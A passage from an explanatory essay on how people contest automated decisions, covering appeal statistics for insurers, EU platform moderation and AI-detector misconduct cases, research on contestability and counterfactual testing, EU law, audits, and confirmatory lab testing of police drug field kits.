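The range can be narrowed by assuming that people with good cases are more likely to appeal than people with bad ones. The unappealed refusals must then be wrong less often than the appealed ones, so the overall error rate in the example would be at most 80%. The assumption is plausible where doctors pick out the strongest cases to appeal. It is much less safe where people miss the deadline because a letter went to the wrong address, which has nothing to do with how good their case is.

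Checking a random sample of the unappealed decisions would narrow the range much further. If a quarter of the sample were wrong, the best estimate of the error rate for the whole group would be 9.6% + 0.25 × 88%, or about 32%. Michigan's review did something similar, but only after the agency had taken people's wages.

### Removed posts and suspended accounts

Online platforms handle far more appeals than insurers. Under the Digital Services Act, users in the European Union can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post based on official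 data. Among the large video platforms, the rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 46.2% at TikTok.

The number of these decisions that were automated is hard to establish for companies other than TikTok, which marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found that other companies' records conflict. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, yet apparently handled them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

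A high reversal rate can go with a low measured error rate when few people appeal. For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported about 259 million actions taken on its own initiative and 15.4 million user complaints, roughly one for every 17 actions. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions, equal to 46% of the complaints but less than 3% of the actions. The comparison is rough, because some complaints concern other kinds of decision and the EU database contains only 169 million such actions.

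TikTok also said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Counting every unappealed action as correct would give a similar figure, about 97.2%. This may be a coincidence, but an accuracy figure is convincing only if the company has checked a fair sample of the decisions that nobody disputed.

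Very few users go on to take their case to an independent body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided, partly because platforms often failed to participate.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. When it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. That figure also includes complaints that a platform had left harmful posts up; for posts the platform had removed, the rate was 52%.

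The problem was worst for suspended accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about them but received the relevant content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in about a third of those. A user who wins by default may still have no account, because the rulings do not bind the platform. Staying silent therefore harms a user, who loses the account by not appealing, much more than a platform, which loses only a non-binding ruling.

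Platforms differ in how they treat these rulings. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where some of them work. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of its TikTok cases but in fewer than 7% of its cases against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Someone who knew this might reasonably decide not to dispute a Meta decision, even with a strong case.

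Many users never reach an out-of-court dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe, which is one of these bodies, complained in its *Transparency Report* (2025) that platforms were keeping them "Europe's best-kept secret", although the law requires platforms to tell users about them. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's internal appeals make it hard for users to explain their side or add evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

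### Students accused of using AI

Universities that use AI-text detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, usually ask the student to respond before deciding. But a student can still give up because fighting the accusation takes too long or seems hopeless.

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents cited in Y94's *University Wrongly Accused Students of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* (2025). A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" but said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them.

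The Australian Catholic University used a detector made by Turnitin. Its guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, told staff to treat the detector's result as an initial flag and never as the only evidence for an allegation. But NDTV reported in *Australian University Caught Using AI To Wrongly Accuse Students Of Cheating* that, in practice, the case against a student could rest on a single detector report, and the student had to prove their innocence.

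A detector's score is hard to contest because it gives the student nothing to check. A plagiarism report shows the passage the student supposedly copied, so both sides can compare the two texts. A detector gives a percentage and highlights sentences, but there is no original to compare them with. The student has to offer indirect evidence, such as drafts. Futurism reports that staff at the university asked for handwritten notes and entire internet search histories. A paramedic student who had not cheated said that when the alternative was repeating a unit, "you just do what they want".

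Waiting for a decision also harmed students. Madeleine, a nursing student, was applying for graduate jobs when the university accused her (Bergin, 2025). The investigation took six months, during which her transcript said "results withheld". A student who expected to win might still have preferred a quick penalty to half a year without results. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

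A quarter of the referrals were dismissed, but the rest were not necessarily correct. Some of those students may have cheated, and others may have been innocent but unable to prove it. A case described by UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, suggests how little it can take to win. At the hearing, staff asked the student one question and conceded that everyone there knew how unreliable the detector was. The university dropped the allegation the following week. If the student had confessed to avoid the hearing, as many innocent students did in Dervan and Edkins's experiment, nobody would have made that concession.

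### Why people stay silent

Appeal statistics show how many people appealed but not why others didn't, which surveys can partly explain. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal. Only 40% of those surveyed believed they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

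People in Medicare were more likely to know about this right than people with marketplace plans (58% versus 34%), and Medicare Advantage refusals also lead to far more appeals than marketplace refusals. Not knowing about the right may explain some of the difference in appeals. But a patient whose insurer has refused a future treatment has more reason to appeal than one whose hospital has sent a duplicate bill, and the doctor may file the appeal for the patient.

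None of these figures separates opacity from cost, ignorance and fatigue, which is hard to do because opacity can cause the other three. If the Robodebt letters had clearly explained the averaging, people would have known that they had a good case and which payslips they needed. But a better explanation would not have helped people like Mendyk. She did not know about the accusation, and the letter would have gone to the same old address.

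Institutions can also wear people down. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found that organisations often denied responsibility, restricted ways to complain, avoided scrutiny, or made limited concessions and delayed. The researchers chose well-documented cases, many of them high-profile, so the study cannot show how common this resistance is, and it would miss people who gave up quietly when their letters went unanswered.

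### Appeals written with chatbots

People can now use a chatbot to draft an appeal, and KFF expects AI tools to help both patients and doctors challenge refusals. These tools mainly lower the testing cost. In the earlier example of a £600 debt, an appeal cost £350 and saved an expected £300. If a chatbot cut the cost to £200 by explaining the rules and writing the letter, the person would do better to appeal.

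A chatbot should make the most difference where people already have the evidence but were put off by the form, the legal language or the price of advice. It cannot supply payslips they have lost or content that a platform will not release, and it does not help someone who never opened the letter. It could also mislead people about their chances, for example by citing a rule that does not exist.

More appeals would also change what reversal rates mean. Suppose that appeals in the insurance example rise from 12 to 40 of every 100 refusals, and 20 succeed. The insurer then corrects about twice as many errors, and the possible range for its error rate narrows to between 20% and 80%. But the reversal rate falls from 80% to 50%, which readers could mistake for a sign that the insurer had become more accurate or the appeals had become frivolous.

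Institutions that receive more appeals may try to limit them. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from users who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. There is no sign that chatbots wrote those complaints. But under a rule like this, users can be penalized for losing, which is not true of most appeals outside court. A user who cannot tell why a post came down has no good way to judge whether a complaint will count as unfounded.

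## Contestability: explanation, access to evidence and a forum that can correct

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only if the person appealing has grounds and someone with the power to change the decision considers them. Researchers discuss these conditions under the term "contestability" but disagree about how much it should cover.

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) define contestability broadly in *Contestable AI by Design*. They consider a system contestable if it is open to human intervention from the design stage onwards, not only after it has produced a decision. They draw on earlier research to list five features such a system should have: built-in safeguards, controls that let people correct a result, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outsiders to examine the system. They add six practices for developers, such as quality checks after launch and third-party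 oversight. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) also define contestability broadly in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define the term much more narrowly, as information a person can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. The information need only show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for evidence that should make decision-makers reverse a decision by their own standards. For example, a university that wants to punish only students who cheated should drop its case against a student who can show that she didn't, whatever score the detector gave her essay.

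The narrow definition is more relevant to a person's choice between contesting and conceding, because it concerns the grounds they have as the deadline approaches. But good grounds do not help without a reviewer who can act on them. Alfrink and colleagues include such a reviewer in contestability, while Huang and Grote treat this as a background condition.

Contestability differs from explanation and recourse. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. Explanation means she learns that the bank judged her debts too high for her income. Recourse means she can change something about her situation to get a better result next time, for example if she would qualify after paying off £5,000. Contestability means she can find out that the bank has counted a debt she repaid last year, and use this to have the refusal reconsidered.

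Recourse presupposes that the decision was correct, so it does little for someone who is wrongly accused. If a detector flags a student's essay, the student could learn to write in a style that it doesn't flag, but the allegation would still stand.

### Five ways a challenge can fail

Matthew Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five things that a person may lack when challenging an automated decision.

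| What is missing | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A lender rejects an application without saying why | A duty to explain |
| Evidence | The lender blames "insufficient credit history", but the applicant cannot check its assessment | Access to the data, comparable cases or the system |
| A forum | A platform tells a user when it removed a post but offers no appeal | A duty to hear appeals |
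| Standards | A platform hears appeals, but its reviewers can decide as they like | Published criteria and past rulings |
| A remedy | A credit bureau admits a mistake but leaves the record unchanged | A duty to correct |

Several of these gaps have already appeared. A student accused because of a detector's percentage lacks evidence, a sub-postmaster who could only call a helpline had no real forum, and a social media user who wins a non-binding ruling may have no remedy.

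Missing standards and remedies can also discourage people from contesting decisions. Without standards, even a lawyer with a good case would find it hard to estimate the chance of losing. A missing remedy makes winning worth less. In the earlier example of a £600 benefit debt, an even chance of winning was worth £300, so an appeal that cost £200 made sense. If the agency carried out only half of the rulings against it, the same appeal would be worth £150, and the person would do better to pay the debt.

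Stewart argues that law and research have concentrated on missing reasons and neglected missing evidence.

### Success with and without evidence

To support this argument, Stewart collected 168 mostly American legal and regulatory disputes from 2012 to 2025 over automated decisions. Full access meant the challengers obtained the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or comparable cases. Success meant a favourable judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

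| Evidence access | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Altogether, challengers with some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those with none won 1 of 11. That one win came after California's unemployment agency locked many people out of their benefits, and it owed more to public anger and pressure from legislators than to legal argument.

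The explanation made almost no difference to the outcome. Challengers with access to evidence won 92% to 94% of the time whether they received a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost.

The six challenges that failed despite full access to evidence were all lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, and concludes that evidence can get a challenger past one obstacle but the law can still block them at the next. The platform cases are weak support for this conclusion because "full access" overstates what the plaintiffs had. Courts dismissed the cases early, before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents.

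Stewart says the overall pattern almost certainly reflects selection effects. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed. Government agencies, which can compel companies to hand over data, had access in every resolved case they brought. The cases also exclude people who conceded without a formal challenge.

The small number of cases without access is another problem. One success in 11 closed cases is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 41%. Most of the cases without access, 17 in all, were still open. If all 17 succeeded and every open case with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it.

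Stewart also did all the coding alone. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he gave the same answer about access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that another coder would agree. One table in the paper counts 11 resolved cases without access, but another counts 13. The text also describes three losing cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as having access, but the case list records them as having none.

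The rule for borderline cases matters more. If challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as "the system penalizes applicants over 50", Stewart counted them as having partial access. If they could say only that the system was biased, he counted them as having none. Two workers might receive the same information from a company, but only the one who spotted a pattern would count as having partial access. People with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so the rule builds part of the result into the categories.

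Some challengers without access to the evidence also lost for other reasons. Of the 13 losses in the case list by challengers without access, three came about because the challengers had to go to private arbitration instead of court, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took no action. Stewart classifies these challengers as lacking a forum. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that explanations alone win cases, but it cannot show how many more people would win or decide to contest if they had access to the evidence.

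### How institutions resist

In the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, some organisations responded to challenges by denying responsibility. When a passenger complained that Air Canada's chatbot had given misleading advice about fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said that employers made the hiring decisions, but a court did not accept that this exempted it from discrimination law.

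Others play down the harm or defend the system. Arkansas used a scoring tool to set hours of home care for people on Medicaid, and nearly half of the recipients had large cuts. Officials pointed out that some people had gained hours and called the tool "much more objective" than human assessors. They also argued that recipients had to finish the agency's appeals process before going to court, but the state's supreme court rejected that argument. The agency then made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a wider audit.

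These tactics can defeat a person who has good evidence. Making an exception for one plaintiff removes the person with the strongest reason to continue and leaves the decisions about everyone else in place. Australia's government did much the same when it cancelled the debt in the first Robodebt test case.

Secrecy was another common tactic. In Houston, teachers could not examine the formula that rated them by their pupils' test results, because the school district said it was proprietary. They sued, and under a 2017 settlement the district could keep the formula secret but agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who had no way to challenge them.

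Some challengers won quickly without testing the system. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, the results that decide university places in England. Students protested, and within days the government went back to teacher-assessed grades. Pi and colleagues found three other disputes that ended within the year. In all four, the harm was immediate, the responsible institution was obvious and a cheap alternative was available. A benefit claimant who receives a wrong calculation alone at home lacks the students' visibility, so evidence matters more to that person.

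### Idaho's care budgets

A long dispute in Idaho shows what access to evidence can change, and how much more is needed after people get it. Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for services that help adults with developmental disabilities live in the community, and the state's health department used a formula to set each person's annual budget. In January 2012, participants sued over cuts to their budgets in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

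The department called the formula a trade secret. Participants could see that their budgets had fallen, but not whether this was because their needs had changed, their assessment contained a mistake or the formula was faulty. According to the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represented the participants, the state had to reveal the formula early in the case. Richard Eppink, one of those lawyers, later said that the state threw out about two thirds of its historical records as unusable and built the formula on the rest.

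In March 2016 the federal court ruled for the participants. ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* quotes its finding that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". According to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, a settlement later that year let participants copy their assessments, including the assessor's scoring booklet, and required clearer notices about budget changes and appeals. Participants could then check for wrong entries without hiring a lawyer to obtain the record.

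The department also had to replace the formula. It proposed a new assessment but wanted to keep the manual secret, and the court ruled that it could not. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the judge refused the department's request to reconsider. In November 2023 the participants asked the court to hold the department in contempt, but the judge told them to use the settlement's dispute procedure first. A year later the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to help choose a new tool. The department told the court that it had substantially complied and blamed "unforeseen problems" for the delay. Pi and colleagues report that the court found the department in contempt in March 2025 and that the work was still incomplete in 2026.

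Stewart's case list records *K.W.* as a success with full access. That fairly describes the 2016 ruling, but participants were still waiting for a reliable budget system ten years later. Access was also only one cause of the ruling. Pi and colleagues explain that when the trade-secret claim blocked scrutiny of the formula, the participants argued that the department had given them no real chance to challenge the cuts. The participants also sued as a group with experienced lawyers, whereas one person contesting one year's budget could hardly have paid for an expert to examine the formula.

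### Rerunning the system with altered inputs

Stewart proposes a cheaper way to obtain evidence, called counterfactual interrogation. The person chooses which of the information that went into a decision to change, runs the system again and sees whether the result changes. Companies sometimes give a similar-looking explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if you earned £5,000 more", but the company chooses that comparison and can pick one that reveals nothing embarrassing.

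Under the proposal, someone who receives an adverse decision has 30 days to ask for access to a test copy of the system. They can try up to 50 altered inputs and see the resulting scores, but not the code or the data used to build the system. The test copy must be the version used for the decision. If the organisation has not kept that version, the reviewer presumes in the person's favour.

In Stewart's invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, applies for a job. Screening software gives her 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. With a man's name and a different surname, it rises to 0.58. She can now appeal, and the employer has to justify the differences. Replacing older programming tools on her CV with newer ones also raises the score, to 0.69, but this test is less convincing because these are different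 skills, and the employer may have good reason to prefer the newer ones.

A real applicant did something similar with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company. After it rejected her, she sent an otherwise identical application with a more recent date of birth and was offered an interview, according to the US agency that sued the company for age discrimination. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

Such a test does not always prove that the original decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show that when two nearly identical people should get the same result but don't, at least one result must be wrong, but it could be either. If a name should make no difference, the score for "Maria" may be too low or the score for "Michael" too high. By Huang and Grote's standard, this discrepancy is enough to demand a review, though it may not be enough to get the decision changed.

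Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to justify reversing a decision. One is a mistake in the person's data that changes the result once corrected. The woman in the Robodebt example could enter her real earnings for each fortnight, and the software would show that she owed nothing. To keep demanding the money, the agency would have to reject the output of its own software. Another is relevant information that the system never considered, such as a student's drafts and notes.

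The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models flag a student and 30 do not. Whether or not the student's data justify a flag, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this student. A university that saw this figure would find it hard to treat a single flag as conclusive.

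Rerunning a system is a poor way to find some errors. Huang and Grote give the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She might stumble on the mistake by trying different figures, but the bank could simply show her the record. A sub-postmaster who reran Horizon with the same phantom sale in its records would have got the same shortfall.

People may also not know what to test. A hiring program might treat an applicant worse only for a combination of characteristics, such as race and sex together. Checking every combination of five yes-or-no characteristics takes 31 tests, and checking six takes 63, which exceeds Stewart's limit of 50. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people a caseworker who knows the system and can help choose the tests. Stewart proposes standard sets of tests and publicly funded testing services. Both would reduce the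 person's work but would need funding.

### Gaming and privacy

The usual objection to letting people test a system is that they will learn to cheat it. Huang and Grote add that such cheating could increase inequality, because wealthier people are better able to do it. Stewart replies that 50 tests are far too few to map a complex system, and that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 without teaching anyone to cheat. The housing tests are only partly comparable, because those testers look for discrimination and do not learn how to pass as a good tenant. Stewart accepts that groups who pool their tests are a more serious risk, and would let only licensed representatives test systems that detect fraud.

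The strength of the objection depends on what the system measures. A fraudster who learned which claims escape a fraud filter could exploit that knowledge. But a claimant who learned that Robodebt averaged annual income could only have used this to correct the figure. In cases like that, secrecy protects the agency from challenge and does almost nothing to prevent fraud.

Organisations could also cheat by making a system behave fairly during tests but differently in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections to catch this.

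Privacy is harder to deal with. Huang and Grote point out that repeated tests can let someone reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information. Limiting the number of tests reduces this risk but also makes a person with a good case less likely to find the evidence. Neither paper includes a trial with real applicants, so it is unknown whether people would use such a right, or whether it would make them more willing to contest a decision.

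### What European law provides

The European Union has gone further than most places in giving people rights against automated decisions. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect a person. Where it allows such decisions for a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the regulation barely explains what contesting a decision involves.

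The word "solely" could have made Article 22 easy to avoid, since a credit agency can say that it only produces a score and the lender decides. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself can count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what the person can learn. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company might meet this requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the result, but not by providing only a formula. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator,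 which decides how much the person may see.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to refuse all access, as Idaho did. But the company still chooses which comparisons to explain, and the court did not give people a right to run their own. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can support such a right, along with a right to know when equally good models disagree. No court has adopted this interpretation. The GDPR also does not apply to police investigations, which have separate rules.

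Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right can apply when a person makes the final decision. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Because Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, it may be of little use until those duties apply.

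The Platform Work Directive goes furthest, but only for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform must give written reasons when it suspends a worker's account or refuses payment, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. A court can order the platform to disclose evidence.

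Of Stewart's five gaps, the directive addresses reasons, a forum and a remedy. It is still weak on evidence, because a rider who wants more than the platform's reasons may have to sue. The platform also conducts the first review itself, and it has an interest in upholding its own decision.

### The case for audits first

Some critics think individual rights are the wrong place to start. In their view, ordinary people cannot judge a statistical model and should not have to. Huang and Grote describe proposals to assess a system's effects on society as a whole, or to have independent institutions establish that it is safe, as regulators do with medicines.

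Much of the evidence on appeals supports these critics, since Robodebt's averaging continued despite hundreds of tribunal rulings against it. Suppose a faulty formula wrongly cuts 1,000 people's benefits, 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win. Appeals then correct 80 cuts, while an audit that finds the fault allows the agency to correct all 1,000, including those of people who never opened the letter. An audit also spreads the cost of testing. A £50,000 expert report is too expensive for someone with a £600 debt, but it comes to £50 each for 1,000 people.

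Stewart replies that an audit measures a system's overall performance and is weak evidence about any particular decision. A rejected job applicant cannot use a finding that a program disadvantages some group by 3% to show that her own rejection was a mistake. A model that passes every audit may still give a wrong result for someone because the agency mixed up two people's records. Huang and Grote object that relying on audits alone would leave people with no say in decisions about their own lives.

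Whether to start with an audit or with individual access to data depends on the kind of error. When the same fault affects many people, as in Robodebt, a single audit can find it so that it can be corrected for everyone. When the error is in one person's record, often only that person can recognise it, so they need to see the data. Auditors can also use complaints to decide where to look, and a published audit can give someone grounds for appeal that they could not have afforded to establish alone. But an audit helps in these ways only if the institution publishes it and acts on it, and an institution that fears disclosure, as the Post Office did with Horizon, may avoid commissioning one at all.

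## Checking the evidence before a concession becomes final

A published audit does little for someone who pleads guilty three days after an arrest. Another approach lets a machine's first result start a case, but no guilty plea, penalty or refusal becomes final until a confirmatory test (a second, more reliable check) or independent evidence supports it. If the check happens in every case, the person does not need to suspect an error or pay an expert to find it.

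A check helps only if it can give a different result when the first one is wrong. Human review often fails to do this, because the reviewer may only reread the first result. For example, a benefits officer who checks that the software divided someone's annual income correctly does not learn what the person earned each fortnight. The employer's payroll records would show that.

The fraud program from the first section correctly flagged 900 claims and wrongly flagged 4,950, so 85% of its flags were false. Suppose a second check is equally accurate, catching 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones, but makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons. It would confirm 810 of the correct flags and about 248 of the false ones, reducing the share of false flags to 23%. A reviewer who reread the program's output and approved 98% of both the correct and the false flags would leave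 the share at 85%.

### A two-dollar drug test

The best-measured example of an unconfirmed result comes from the chemical kits that American police often use to test suspicious powders. An officer drops a little powder into a pouch of chemicals and watches for a change of colour. *Busted*, ProPublica's investigation of these kits, describes a common cocaine test that costs about $2 and contains cobalt thiocyanate. This pink liquid turns blue on contact with cocaine, but also with more than 80 other compounds, including some acne medicines and household cleaners. Officers also make mistakes. In one Florida county, sheriff's deputies misunderstood which colours counted as positive and produced 15 false positives for methamphetamine in seven months.

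Police and prosecutors use drug field test kits much as they use automated evidence. The kits are cheap enough for routine use and give a yes or a no. Officers tend to trust them, partly because laboratories rarely report mistakes back. Reason's *Faulty Tests Create Fake Drug Crimes* reports that Houston's former police chief told ProPublica he had not known false positives were a problem. Nobody knows the true error rate of the kits or of police face searches. Most American courts do not admit the kits' results at trial, but prosecutors can still use them to obtain guilty pleas, as they can with a face match that is officially only a lead.

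Drug cases differ from face searches in ways that make them easier to fix. The basic chemistry is public. A kit tests a substance that police have already found and consider suspicious, while a face search may pick one person out of a million, so a positive drug test is much more likely to be right. Most importantly, a laboratory can identify whatever is left of the sample, but no laboratory test can establish with similar certainty that two photographs show the same man. The laboratory separates the substance into its compounds and breaks each one into fragments, whose pattern identifies the compound.

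### How many people the kits wrongly implicate

In *Guilty until Proven Innocent*, written for the Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania, Miller, Heaton and Sturges (2023) made the first national estimate of how many drug arrests involve a colour test kit, about 773,000 a year. They surveyed police departments in the largest cities of each state and received 82 usable replies. The 69 departments without more advanced equipment used colour tests in 49.9% of their drug arrests on average. The researchers multiplied that share by the number of drug arrests in a typical year between 2010 and 2019, which FBI data implied was about 1.55 million.

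Most departments used kits either in nearly every drug arrest or in hardly any, so the average describes few of them. Among departments that used field tests, 60% usually ran them after arresting or citing the person but before the first charge. In those places the kit has more influence on the charge and the plea than on the arrest, so the 773,000 figure is not a count of arrests caused by kits.

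Miller and colleagues needed a false positive rate to estimate how many of these people had no drugs, but nobody has measured one. They instead used the share of suspected drug samples sent to crime laboratories that turned out to contain no controlled substance. That share averaged 3.7% in records from six states and one published study. Applying it to the 773,000 arrests gives about 28,800 people a year, which they round to 30,000.

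The seven rates ranged from 1.3% in Wyoming to 6.6% in Virginia, which would imply anything from about 10,000 to 51,000 people. The substitute could also overstate or understate the true rate. Laboratories receive some samples that nobody tested in the field, and if the kits work at all, those samples are more likely to be harmless than ones that tested positive, which would make the true rate lower. On the other hand, many samples from cases that ended early never reach a laboratory, and if those cases were weaker, the true rate is higher. An audit in Savannah, Georgia, found no drugs in 6 of 39 positive samples (15%), but police may have chosen those cases because they already had doubts.

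The 30,000 are arrests, and nobody knows how many led to convictions. Miller and colleagues sometimes describe them all as wrongful convictions, and elsewhere assume that 90% of them were. Some of the people arrested must have had their charges dropped, as happened in several cases in their report.

In their much smaller survey of prosecutors, 16 of 18 offices (89%) accepted guilty pleas in drug cases without a laboratory test. With so few offices, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. A 2011 study by other researchers supports the general picture, since prosecutors in nine of its ten jurisdictions accepted pleas based on field tests alone.

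All 18 offices required a laboratory test before a trial, so defendants usually get the evidence checked only if they refuse to plead guilty. In one jurisdiction in the 2011 study, prosecutors offered people arrested with less than three grams of a suspected drug a plea to a misdemeanour, a minor offence. If the person refused, prosecutors filed a felony charge and only then sent the substance to the laboratory, so an innocent person had to risk the more serious charge to get it tested.

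### Houston's late results

In August 2010, Houston police searched Amy Albritton's car and tested a crumb from the floor with a drug test kit, which turned blue. ProPublica reports that she faced up to two years in prison and the prosecutor offered 45 days in jail for a guilty plea. She told her court-appointed lawyer she was innocent, but took the deal and served 21 days.

If only days in jail count, a 21-day sentence is better than risking two years unless the chance of conviction is below about 3%. If Albritton had needed to wait in jail more than three weeks for a laboratory result, fighting the charge would have kept her there longer than pleading guilty, even if she was certain to win. But the jail time was a smaller loss than her job and the apartment that came with it, and with a felony record she could not get an interview to manage another building.

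About six months after the arrest, the laboratory tested the crumb and found it was not an illegal drug. Albritton learned this only when ProPublica's reporters tracked her down years later.

The drug section of Houston's laboratory tested samples even after a guilty plea, sometimes years late, although no law required it to. The Texas Tribune (2017) gives this as the reason Harris County led the country in exonerations. Elsewhere, most errors of this kind would never come to light, so the high count doesn't show that Houston's kits or officers were worse.

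ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty before lab tests* reports that a 2014 audit by the district attorney identified 298 people since 2004 who had pleaded guilty before a laboratory tested the evidence and found no drugs. Many could not afford bail. Houston Press reports that some cleared defendants had carried traces too small to detect reliably, so not every case involved a harmless substance.

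ProPublica's own count was 212, and Miller and colleagues note that they pleaded guilty an average of four days after arrest, compared with 22 days for people who did have drugs. This difference does not prove that innocent people plead guilty faster, because the laboratory gave priority to cases still heading for trial. An innocent person who held out for three weeks was therefore more likely to have the charge dropped and so not be counted among the 212.

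Testing alone did not correct these convictions; someone also has to have a duty to act on the results. The National Registry of Exonerations describes the case of Harold Monroe, who pleaded guilty in April 2014, three days after his arrest, and received 90 days in jail. Six days later the laboratory found no drugs and sent a report to the district attorney's office, where it went unnoticed for months along with hundreds of others.

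The district attorney then stopped accepting guilty pleas in field-test cases until the laboratory had confirmed the drugs. Prosecutors in Travis County, which includes Austin, had made a similar change in 2013 after finding a dozen false positives in six months. In Houston, drug convictions fell markedly and dismissals rose sharply, according to ProPublica's *Prosecutors in Portland Change Policy on Drug Convictions*.

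This is what should happen if innocent people who would once have pleaded guilty now have their charges dropped. But ProPublica gives no figures, and prosecutors may also have dropped cases against guilty people because the samples were too small or the tests took too long. Drug exonerations fell too, from 48 in 2016 to 10 in 2017, but The Texas Tribune's *Study finds Harris County decreased exonerations last year* (2018) links this to the county working through old cases, so the drop is weak evidence about the new rule's effect.

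Houston's police stopped using the drug test kits in 2017 because they feared that officers would touch or inhale fentanyl. Officers would instead judge a substance by its look, feel and packaging. ABA Journal's *Houston police end use of drug tests that helped produce wrongful convictions* quotes the county's chief public defender warning that this could produce even more wrongful convictions. With a laboratory rule in place, worse guesses at the roadside should lead mainly to more wrongful arrests, because a plea still has to wait for the lab result.

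### Testing on request or in every case

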